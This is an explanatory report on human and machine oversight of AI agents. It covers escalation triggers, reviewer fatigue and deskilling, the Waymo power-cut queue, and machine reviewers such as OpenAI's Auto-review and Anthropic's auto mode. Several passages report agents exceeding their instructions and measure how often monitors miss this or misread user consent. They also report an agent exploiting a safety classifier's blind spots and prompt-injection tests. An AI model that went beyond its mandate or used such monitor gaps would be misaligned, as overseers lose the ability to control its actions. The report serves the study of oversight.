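Mackworth's work had shown that even motivated people can't attend for long to a display on which almost nothing happens. Bainbridge also pointed out that designers often automate a decision because a computer can weigh more factors than a person can, and do it faster. The operator then can't work out the decision herself in time to check it, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

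Taking over from an automated system is hard because skills fade without use and people recall knowledge less easily when they seldom need it. People also learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge warned that the first operators of an automated plant might do well only because they had learned to run it by hand, which their successors would not have done. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

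Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this argument to AI agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". As an agent takes over the work, its user gets less practice at gathering evidence and weighing alternatives, so they become a worse judge of the agent's work and approve more of it. Newcomers may never acquire these skills. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add that developers sometimes train agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training could lead agents to produce more work like that, which would weaken review further. The paper presents this feedback loop as a possibility and does not test it.

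#### Direct evidence of skill loss

To show that automation erodes a skill, researchers have to measure how well people work without the automation. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues did this in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). They studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI that points out suspicious growths during colonoscopies, and looked only at colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

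This is a large drop in a short time, and it occurred among specialists. But patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so differences in the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain part of the drop.

Evidence from aviation suggests that some skills fade more than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Reviewers mainly need these mental skills. But the experiment did not follow the pilots over time, so it shows which skills were weak more clearly than why.

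Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also cite brain recordings that showed reduced connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with the help of a language model. This may mean only that the essay writers were making less effort at the time. It doesn't show that they had become worse at writing or at judging someone else's writing.

The doctors and pilots used automation as part of their own work and were not full-time reviewers. The programming experiment partly fills this gap, since less skilled programmers resolved fewer faults, but it compared different people and did not measure whether reviewing had reduced their skill. It is therefore plausible that reviewing erodes reviewers' skill, and there is some indirect support for this, but the size of the effect is unknown. One suggested safeguard is to have reviewers regularly do the work without the agent. If a hospital's pharmacist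 placed all the orders herself one day a week, she would also keep in touch with the wholesalers.

#### Whether people, tools or better AI will solve the problem

Some people expect the decline to be modest and temporary because they think users will learn to judge agents, as they learned to judge search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine returns results for users to evaluate, while an agent asks users to authorise actions within a plan that is still unfolding. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. The programming study gives some support to both sides, since participants improved after they learned what they had missed, but those with more experience of agents did no better. People may well adapt if someone shows them their errors, but this rarely happens when the faults are silent.

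Another objection is that reviewers mainly need better explanations and records. The three authors partly agree, but argue that explanations can make people too trusting and that no interface can make up for exhausting shifts. The browser display is a good reason for caution, since it raised confidence but left the hit rate unchanged. But it was one design tested on 12 people, and a display that draws on information from outside the agent might do better.

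The strongest objection is that human review will become unnecessary once developers can make AI systems reliably do what people want. One reply is that nobody has demonstrated this yet, and that an agent serving users with conflicting needs could always fail some of them. Making agents more reliable would still prevent a great deal of harm, but it would also make the reviewer's job harder because faults would be rarer. If a pharmacist reviews 50 orders a day and 1% are faulty, she sees a fault every two days on average. If only one order in 10,000 is faulty, she sees one every 200 working days, and may by then have forgotten what a fault looks like.

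## How a case reaches a human reviewer in time

If only one order in 10,000 is faulty, a pharmacist who reads every order spends nearly all her time on sound ones. The hospital could instead let the agent place most orders alone and send her only the doubtful ones. Passing a case from an AI system to a person is called escalation, and it needs a trigger, which is a rule or program that picks the cases.

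A good trigger saves the reviewer time and helps her stay attentive. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 orders are faulty, and the trigger flags 60 of those along with 198 sound ones. Nearly a quarter of the orders she reviews are then faulty, so she has a reason to keep looking. But she can't stop the other 40 faulty orders, because they go straight to the wholesalers without her seeing them.

### Three kinds of trigger

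The simplest trigger is a fixed rule based on the type of action. The hospital might require review for any order above €5,000, any controlled drug and any new supplier. The rule applies however confident the agent is, and staff can read it and argue about it. But it was written for ordinary weeks, so it may miss cases that need review in unusual ones.

A second approach is for the agent to estimate the probability that each order is wrong and escalate orders whose estimate exceeds a limit. In familiar conditions the hospital can check these estimates, since about 5% of the orders with an estimate of 5% should turn out to be wrong. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested several ways of producing such estimates and found that the estimates became less reliable as the data moved further from the training data.

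A classifier can be very confident about an unfamiliar case partly because its confidence typically grows with distance from the boundary it has learned between two kinds of case. A case unlike anything in training can lie very far from that boundary. Matthias Hein, Maksym Andriushchenko and Julian Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that a common type of neural network gives very confident answers for almost all inputs that lie far enough from the training data.

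AI agents on long tasks also give few warnings. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, an agent, tool or checking program flagged a problem only 31% of the time, and none of the responses to those flags removed the error.

The third kind of trigger is a separate program that compares each case with the training data and escalates the unusual ones, even if the agent is confident. These programs can misjudge what is unusual. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles, and the models assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to those photographs.

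In the flood, all three triggers can let the same faulty order through.

| Trigger | What it escalates needlessly | Why it misses the order to the flooded wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule by type of action | Sound orders that are large or go to a new supplier | The product, amount and supplier all count as routine |
| The agent's own uncertainty | Orders where the agent is unsure but right | Orders like this one have always arrived, so the agent is confident |
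| Separate measure of novelty | Harmless oddities, such as a new pack size | Every value in the order is within its normal range |

The hospital can narrow this gap by basing its fixed rules on consequences. If the pharmacist reviews every order that a ward can't do without, she will see the insulin order however ordinary it looks. She will also see many sound insulin orders, which brings back some of the approval fatigue that escalation was meant to prevent. A novelty program would work better with information from outside the ordering system, such as flood warnings matched to suppliers' addresses.

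Reviewing a random sample can catch faults that no one thought to write a trigger for. If the agent sends 60 orders to the flooded wholesaler and the hospital reviews a random 1% of all orders, the chance that at least one of the 60 reaches the pharmacist is 45%. With a 5% sample, it is 95%. She still has to recognise the fault before she can stop or cancel the other orders.

### When asking is worth the cost

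A system should escalate a case when the expected loss from acting is greater than the expected loss from asking. C. K. Chow worked out an early version of this rule for pattern-recognition machines in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). For the pharmacist, it can use the same quantities as the earlier test of whether review pays. Let q be the probability that this particular order is faulty, and W the cost of her time plus any harm from the wait. The agent should ask when:

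q·L > W + q·(1 − H)·L + (1 − q)·F·B

The left side is the expected loss if the agent acts alone. The right side includes the faults the pharmacist would miss and the sound orders she would block, because she can make mistakes.

This example uses the earlier figures for a pharmacist who knows floods (L = €5,000, B = €500, H = 0.80 and F = 0.10) and adds a €50 cost for asking her, made up of €20 for her time and €30 for the wait. If an order has a 2% chance of being faulty, the expected loss is €100 from acting without asking and €119 from asking, so the agent should go ahead. At 5%, the expected loss is €250 from acting and about €148 from asking, so it should ask. The expected losses are equal at about 2.5%.

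During the flood, the agent may still put the chance of a fault at 1% when it is really 60%. By the agent's figures, acting costs €50 and asking about €110, so it places the order. At the true probability, acting costs €3,000 and asking €670. The rule is sound, but it gives the wrong answer because the agent whose judgement is in doubt supplies q. Designers can limit the damage by setting a minimum value of q for orders with serious consequences. With a minimum of 5%, the agent here would always ask, which amounts to a fixed rule for those orders.

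The rule also depends on how good the reviewer is at each kind of case. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed that a system should learn when to defer by considering the strengths and weaknesses of the person who receives its cases. This makes sense in ordinary weeks, but in a flood that is new to the pharmacist too, her past results may be as outdated as the agent's.

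### Robots that ask for help

Robotics researchers have worked on this problem for years, because a person who teaches a robot can't watch it constantly. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), by Ryan Hoque and colleagues, uses two triggers, one for novelty and one for risk:

1. Several copies of the robot's control program train on different samples of human demonstrations. If the copies propose very different actions, the robot treats the situation as novel.
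2. Another model estimates the probability that the robot will complete its task from its current position. A low probability means high risk.
3. The robot hands control to a person if either novelty or risk passes its limit.
4. It takes control back once its own proposed action is close to what the person is doing and the risk has fallen.

The risk trigger is needed because a familiar situation can still be difficult. A robot may have been in the same position over a hole many times and still be likely to jam the peg. The person chooses roughly how often the robot may ask for help, and the method uses situations the robot has already met to set its limits accordingly. In one study, ten participants each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. Both the robots and the participants did better than with the next-best method.

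However, the copies all learn from the same person's demonstrations, so they can agree on a mistake. The budget for help also causes problems when everything becomes unfamiliar at once, because the robot either asks far more often than the person planned for or takes risks it would normally have referred to the person.

Later methods deal with parts of this problem. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022), from Hoque and colleagues, allocates a few people among many robots, with the most urgent cases first. In *Robots That Ask for Help* (2023), by Allen Ren and colleagues, a robot that plans with a language model uses a set of test tasks to work out which next steps are plausible enough to consider, and asks for help if more than one remains. This guarantees a chosen success rate on average, but only if new tasks come from the same distribution as the test tasks, which would not be true in a flood. *Conformalized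 Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) adjusts the robot's uncertainty as people correct it during use, so the robot can adapt to a change after some corrections.

### How an AI's silence affects its other advice

When an AI abstains on some cases, people may treat its advice on the others differently. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a series of personal finance decisions. Some participants received AI advice on every decision. The others had an AI that sometimes abstained, and they knew it advised selectively. The researchers chose the abstentions at random and kept advice quality the same in both groups, so any difference came from how people responded to the abstentions.

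People who considered themselves financially knowledgeable accepted more of the AI's advice when it sometimes abstained, while those who did not tended to accept less. The researchers suggest that self-described experts find it tiring to keep weighing someone else's recommendation against their own opinion, and that abstention gives them a rest. Their acceptance usually declined over repeated decisions, but less so when the AI sometimes abstained.

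In that experiment the advice was always sound, so accepting more of it was an improvement. An exploratory analysis also suggested that abstention made the self-described experts more accurate. In the flood, accepting more advice could be harmful. If the agent refers the unusual orders to an experienced pharmacist but recommends placing the order with the flooded wholesaler, she may be more likely to accept that recommendation. A newcomer might instead lose confidence in the agent's sound advice. The experiment didn't test an AI that abstained on the easy cases and was confidently wrong on the hard ones, so both possibilities are conjecture.

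### When many systems ask at once

Even a perfect trigger helps only if a reviewer is free to respond. If 1,000 machines each have a 1% chance of sending a request in any given minute, independently of one another, about 10 requests arrive per minute, and more than 20 would be very rare. Twenty reviewers who each take 30 seconds per case can clear 40 a minute, so the operator appears to have plenty of spare capacity.

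New conditions make the machines send requests at the same time, for the same reason. Suppose a power cut raises requests to 120 a minute and the reviewers can handle 40. The queue grows by 80 a minute. After ten minutes it reaches 800 cases, and a new case waits 20 minutes. If requests then drop back to 10 a minute, the reviewers need almost 27 more minutes to clear the backlog.

Unfamiliar cases may also take longer to review. If each takes a minute instead of 30 seconds, 1,000 cases are waiting after ten minutes, and a new one waits 50 minutes. The reviewers could keep up by spending only 10 seconds on each case, but that kind of time pressure makes people miss faults. Reid and colleagues identify a failure mode of systems with many AI agents in which oversight saturates faster than people can intervene.

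Waiting also changes when the agent should defer. If a long queue raises the cost of waiting for the pharmacist from €30 to €400, the agent should ask her only when the chance of a fault is above about 12%, instead of 2.5%. An order with a 10% chance of a fault, which the agent would have sent to her on a quiet day, now goes out without review.

### Driverless cars in a power cut

Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, depends on this kind of escalation. Its cars drive themselves but can request advice from remote assistants. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

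On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human assistant to confirm that they can proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and contributed to congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its service was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

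According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's public utilities regulator, the first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level and answers took longer. Some cars stayed at intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops as cars. After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. It doesn't say how long requests waited, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the delay came from the queue.

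*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's emergency services, lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of their time on the phone on hold, including much of one 53-minute call. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, because cars already on the street still had to get off it.

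A single car can usually stop and wait safely for an answer, but this was much less safe when many cars did it on the same streets. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have had to free certain cars first. A queue that treats every request as a separate case would not sort the requests in that order.

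Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and can mark an area as blacked out. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), cars that receive this information don't need to contact an assistant at dark lights. One decision can therefore replace hundreds of nearly identical ones. This is a sensible way to shorten the queue, but it removes a check from each intersection, and a mistake in the shared message would affect every car that receives it. This approach also works only for types of emergency Waymo has prepared for.

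Outsiders cannot easily judge whether 70 assistants are enough. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that Waymo and six other companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff help the cars.

### The wrong answer about a school bus

A prompt answer can also do harm. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, when an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. The car sent a query to a human assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no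 crash.

The trigger had worked, since the car stopped and sent the right question to a human reviewer. It could have stayed safely where it was with little downside, but the reviewer's answer led it to act illegally.

All seven companies had told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and the office regards this incident as a reason to doubt that. It also asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence played a part, since about half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and need only a local licence. This assistant was in the United States, where Waymo reports an average delay of 0.15 seconds. A delay that short would hardly matter when the bus was standing still. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March 2026.

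The assistant's answer explains at most part of the wider problem. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo had blamed earlier incidents partly on its software, which made cars slow or stop for a bus and then continue. The company recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 to update the software. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the US road safety regulator later opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo says it has significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026.

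### Alarm overload in hospitals

Hospitals have struggled for decades with systems that call for human attention too often. Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the patient monitors in five intensive care units for *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014). In 31 days, the monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but staff heard an average of 187 per bed per day. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms that warned of irregular heart rhythms and found that 89% were false.

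Clinicians dismiss most drug safety warnings. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, found override rates of 49% to 96%. Many of those overrides were probably correct, since a doctor may already know about an interaction and accept it. But clinicians who are usually right to dismiss warnings can easily dismiss one that matters. Ancker and colleagues estimated that acceptance dropped by 30% for each additional reminder during a visit.

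An alert system can issue far more alerts in a new setting, as happened in hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many American hospitals use software that alerts staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues found that daily alerts rose by 43% as the pandemic began, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Some of these alerts may have been justified, because the remaining patients were sicker on average. But in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Samuel Finlayson and colleagues report that staff at the University of Michigan's hospital switched the system off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts.

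The sepsis software sent too many alerts, the opposite fault to the pharmacist's agent, which sends none when conditions change. But switching the software off also stopped its correct alerts. A trigger that fires too often can therefore leave reviewers without a warning, just like one that fails to detect the change.

### Limits on a reviewer's workload

Limiting how many cases each reviewer handles can help protect reviewers. US federal rules, for example, allow one person to screen at most 100 cervical smear slides for signs of cancer in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work. In 2013, a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that a laboratory's average not exceed 70 slides a day if it uses a machine to pick out the parts of each slide for a person to examine. Reviewers who use a machine to speed up the search may therefore need a lower limit than the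 law sets.

Software can also account for workload when it distributes cases. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), by Jean Alves and colleagues, proposes a method for fraud detection that keeps each reviewer within a workload limit while assigning cases to the reviewers most likely to judge them correctly. The researchers tested it with simulated reviewers, so it is unclear how well it would work with real people who get tired or face a new kind of fraud.

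Another option is to regulate the response time. A California law, AB 1777, gave driverless-car companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds. The San Francisco agencies also ask regulators to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet and that companies test in exercises with the city. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage shows a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

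A limit on cases per reviewer leaves open what happens to the cases above it. A laboratory slide can wait until tomorrow, but a car at an intersection can't. The operator therefore also has to limit how many machines are running, based on how often they ask for help in an emergency rather than on an ordinary day. In the queue example, 20 reviewers can support 4,000 machines if 1% of them ask for help each minute, but only about 333 if 12% do. An operator with 1,000 machines would have to bring two thirds of them to a safe stop early in the power cut, before the queue builds up.

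## Human reviewers compared with machine reviewers

An operator with too few human reviewers can also have programs do some of the reviewing. A machine reviewer approves or blocks actions as a person would, but can handle far more of them. There are three main kinds:

- A fixed rule is a condition that a person has written, such as "block any order to a wholesaler on the closed list".
- A trained classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort actions into sound and faulty.
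- A second AI model is a general-purpose language model that reads the proposed action and some written instructions, then approves or denies it.

Companies often combine them, with rules for the obvious cases and a model for the rest.

| | Person | Fixed rule | Trained classifier | Second AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Seconds to hours | Almost instant | Almost instant | Usually seconds |
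| Cost of one more review | High | Almost nothing | Very low | Low, but rises with the amount it reads |
| Consistency | Varies with fatigue and workload | Complete | High | Fairly high |
| Local facts | Can look, phone and remember | Only what its author put in | Only what its data record | Only what it receives or can look up |
| Authority | Can change the goal and answer for the result | None beyond the rule | None of its own | Can infer what a person wants, but not decide it |
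| Unfamiliar settings | May notice, given time and outside information | Applies the rule regardless | Often fails far from its training data | Can reason about new cases, but unevenly |

A machine reviewer's consistency is a drawback when the agent repeats a mistake. If the agent sends the same faulty order ten times, a machine reviewer that misses the first will probably miss all ten. A pharmacist who has a 20% chance of catching it each time, independently, has an 89% chance of stopping at least one, and can then look for the others. But if she misses the fault because nobody has told her about the flood, she will probably miss all ten too.

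### What the developers report

Companies have replaced human approval most extensively for coding agents, which otherwise ask their users for permission many times a day. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's system for its coding agent, Codex. The agent works in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can do little damage. When it wants to act outside the sandbox, a second AI model considers the user's request, the security policy and the likely consequences, then approves or denies the action. The second model gives a reason for each denial, and after more than half of denials the agent finds an acceptable alternative.

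In an example based on OpenAI's own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox. The second model reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. Of those seven cases, the agent found another way in four and stopped to ask a person in three. With manual approval, a person would have had to answer all 720 requests.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar system for the company's coding agent. Some low-risk types of action go ahead without review, and a second AI model reviews the rest in two stages. It first quickly decides whether to allow or block each action, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, it reconsiders more carefully.

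The table shows the error rates that the two companies report for their own products.

| Machine reviewer | Faults missed | Sound actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Auto-review | 9.7% of invented cases where an agent exceeded its instructions | 0.9% of actions that users had approved |
| Anthropic's auto mode, first stage only | 6.6% of real cases where an agent exceeded its instructions | 8.5% of employees' real traffic |
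| Anthropic's auto mode, both stages | 17% of the same real cases | 0.4% of the same traffic |

In signal detection terms, Anthropic's second stage raises sensitivity (d′) from about 2.9 to 3.6 and the response threshold (c) from about −0.1 to 0.8. The reviewer becomes better at telling faulty actions from sound ones, but also much readier to approve any action. These figures are rough because the misses and false alarms come from different sets of actions.

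The 17% also comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took these actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test contains no faults that everyone overlooked.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the machine reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. The user would have been better placed to judge this, because she knows what she meant. Her advantage comes more from her authority to approve the action than from skill at reviewing, and she loses it if she stops reading the approval requests.

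Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of requests under the manual system, and some months later gave a figure of 97%. Trębacz and colleagues report that their machine reviewer approves about 99%, but they give no human approval rate. These rates don't show whether humans or machines review better. The difference between how Anthropic's users treat plans and individual requests is more informative, since they reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests. They may find plans easier to judge, or see fewer of them.

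### A test with a thousand reviewers

To compare people with auto mode, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it had no harmful effect. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

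Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through. The human testers blocked only six of these, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% overall. Having both reviewers would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The experiment also measured approval fatigue directly, which earlier studies had not done. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's block rate stayed the same. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when the command would appear.

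There are other reasons to be careful with these results. Anthropic sells the product, the testers were not working on their own projects, and the company gives no false-alarm rate for either side in this experiment. The commands were also obviously dangerous, so the test measured attention to familiar faults and doesn't show how people or machines handle dangerous commands that look safe. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

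### Outside tests

Anthropic commissioned some tests from other organisations. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened auto mode in response, and the share of attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%, measured partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Trajectory Labs tested whether hostile text in web pages and files could take over an agent, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) would like more independent confirmation of that result.

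The one clearly independent test had much less favorable results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks that made the user's aim clear, but not how much the agent could change or how much risk it could take. An earlier version of auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because over a third of all the actions were of types that it doesn't review.

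In the 160 actions it reviewed, the machine reviewer missed 70.3% of the faults and blocked 31.9% of the sound actions. Its hit rate of 29.7% was slightly lower than its false-alarm rate, so d′ was close to zero, meaning it could not tell faulty actions from sound ones on these tasks.

Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts the company's figures, because the tasks were so different from ordinary work. But work during a flood is also very different from ordinary work. A hospital couldn't rely on a single hit rate for a reviewer that misses 17% of faults on one kind of work and 70% on another. The test had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show that people would have done better.

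### What people know that machine reviewers miss

A result more favourable to human reviewers comes from a study of instruction files in software projects, which tell coding agents in plain language how to behave. No automatic test can show whether such an instruction is right or worth having. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, collected 1,912 valid concerns that people had raised about changes to these files. Three coding agents then reviewed the same changes with access to the whole project. Each agent found between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns, and together they found 6.9%.

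People often commented on missing or untrue content, while AI reviewers paid more attention to formatting and broken links. They differed most over whether an instruction was worth including. People had objected 146 times that an instruction was trivial, and the three AI reviewers together raised only one of those objections. The AI reviewers had the project's files but may not have had its maintainers' sense of what mattered.

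The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the list contained only concerns that people had raised, so valid points that only an agent noticed did not count. Yang and colleagues also don't report how many of the concerns a second person would have found. Two human reviewers often notice different things, so even a good reviewer might score well below 100%. Still, AI tools do much better at reviewing ordinary code. In another test that the paper cites, they recovered 20% to 32% of the points that people had raised.

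People may have noticed things that machines missed, but the study also found that 71.9% of changes to instruction files received no substantive review from anyone.

Machine reviewers make the opposite mistake in hardware design. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested 12 language models on comparing code for computer chips with a written specification. The models rejected about 24% of the correct designs (325 times) and missed faults in about 4% of the faulty ones (59 times). Some models invented requirements that were not in the specification. On a harder set of designs, average accuracy fell from 86% to 67%, and most errors were still false alarms.

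Machine reviewers therefore have no general tendency to be too strict or too lenient. They seem to catch more faults when the specification includes everything that matters. They are more likely to miss faults when the relevant facts are outside it, such as in a maintainer's memory or at a flooded warehouse.

### A classifier that learned from a person

A person can pass on some of her judgement by blocking actions while a program learns from her decisions. William Saunders and colleagues tried this in *Trial without Error* (2017) with an AI agent that learned to play Atari video games by trial and error. The procedure had three steps:

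1. The researchers defined a catastrophe for each game. In Space Invaders, for example, it was shooting one's own shields.
2. A person watched the agent play for about four hours and blocked any action that would have caused a catastrophe.
3. A classifier trained on those decisions took over from the person, and the agent went on learning.

In Pong and Space Invaders, where catastrophes were easy to recognise, the method prevented all of them and the agent still learned to play. An agent that only lost points for catastrophes kept causing them. In Road Runner, which was harder, the classifier reduced catastrophes but didn't eliminate them, because the agent found situations in which the classifier made mistakes.

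This failure is a form of distribution shift caused by the agent itself. The classifier had learned from how the agent played in its first hours, but the agent kept changing after the person left. Any blind spot in the classifier mattered more over time because the agent repeated whatever earned points.

Four hours of human labour per game is manageable, but the researchers concluded that the labour required would be infeasible in more complicated environments. The time required depends mainly on how rare catastrophes are. Suppose a classifier needs 100 examples of catastrophic actions and a person takes one second to check each action. Collecting the examples would take less than three hours if one action in 100 is catastrophic, but more than three years without a break if only one in a million is.

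### Whether a machine reviewer shares the agent's blind spots

The classifier in Road Runner failed on new cases, but it had not learned from the same data as the agent. Critics of machine review worry about shared training data. AI models make some of their mistakes on new cases because of gaps in that data. Companies train their models on much of the same text, so a second model probably has the same gaps and will therefore approve the actions that the first model gets wrong. If the agent and its reviewer have both learned that confirmed orders arrive, neither will flag the order to the flooded wholesaler.

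*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. It compares people with AI models on 3,957 questions of the kind that come up in AI oversight, such as whether an agent's plan is safe or a statement is true. The correlation between errors was 0.60 for two models from different companies and 0.41 for people and models. By the earlier formula for correlated errors, a second reviewer who is wrong 35% of the time would correct about 26% of the first one's errors at the higher correlation and 38% at the lower one. But the human answer was the most common one among three people, an advantage that a lone pharmacist wouldn't have.

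Anthropic's figures weakly support the same conclusion. Auto mode missed 17% of real cases in which its agent overstepped, but only 5.7% of invented attempts to leak data. It may be worse at recognising mistakes made by a closely related model, or the real cases may have been harder to detect. The test with 1,053 people can't show which explanation is right, because researchers, not the agent, wrote the dangerous commands.

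People also make many of the same mistakes as AI models, which is evidence against a strong version of the argument. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* reports a correlation between human and AI forecasting errors of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.22 on another. Part of the higher figure is probably unavoidable, since an event nobody could have foreseen makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction.

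The paper also shows why shared errors matter most when nobody knows how good the AI is in a new setting. Let γ be the most that the errors of the person and the AI might vary together, δ the least that the AI's prediction varies with the truth, and v the share of the variation in the person's judgement that is noise. She can be sure of improving her own predictions with the AI's help only if:

γ < δ·v

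If δ is 0.5, the shared error has to stay below 0.1 when 20% of the variation in a human reviewer's judgement is noise, but it can be up to 0.3 when 60% is noise. The better the reviewer is, the more independent the AI has to be to guarantee any benefit. Asking the AI to argue against the usual view made its errors more independent, but only one of the 12 combinations of instructions and questions produced the most favourable result, a negative correlation.

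The information a reviewer receives may matter as much as its training. A second model that gets flood warnings could stop an agent's order even if both had the same training.

### People who rely on the AI's own account

A person's judgement is partly independent of an AI's, but she can lose that independence if she lets the AI describe the case to her. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of AI help. In one, a model suggested up to three answers, each with a short reason, and people chose from them. In the other, a model divided the question into parts and was supposed to leave the uncertain ones to the person.

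Neither kind of help changed people's overall accuracy by more than about two percentage points. People became more accurate on questions the AI got right, but on those it got wrong, where they needed to correct it, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the first kind of help and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the second. People without help recognised 89.7% of unsafe agent plans, while those with help recognised 81.2% or 84.9%, depending on the kind. The researchers didn't design the comparison to establish cause, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

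Two results suggest why the help failed. On one set of questions, when the model's top answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time. The second method was meant to leave the difficult parts to people, but on one set of questions the model filled in 96% of the parts, so most people were checking its answers and contributing few of their own.

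Anthropic designed its machine reviewer, auto mode, to avoid this problem. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results it received. When the company included them, the reviewer did worse at recognising actions that went too far. Without them, though, the reviewer sometimes can't tell whether the agent looked up a detail or made it up.

A hospital could try the same with the pharmacist by showing her the order and the ward's request before the agent's reasons. Nobody seems to have tested whether this helps human reviewers as it helped the machine reviewer, but it would at least remove one source of shared errors.

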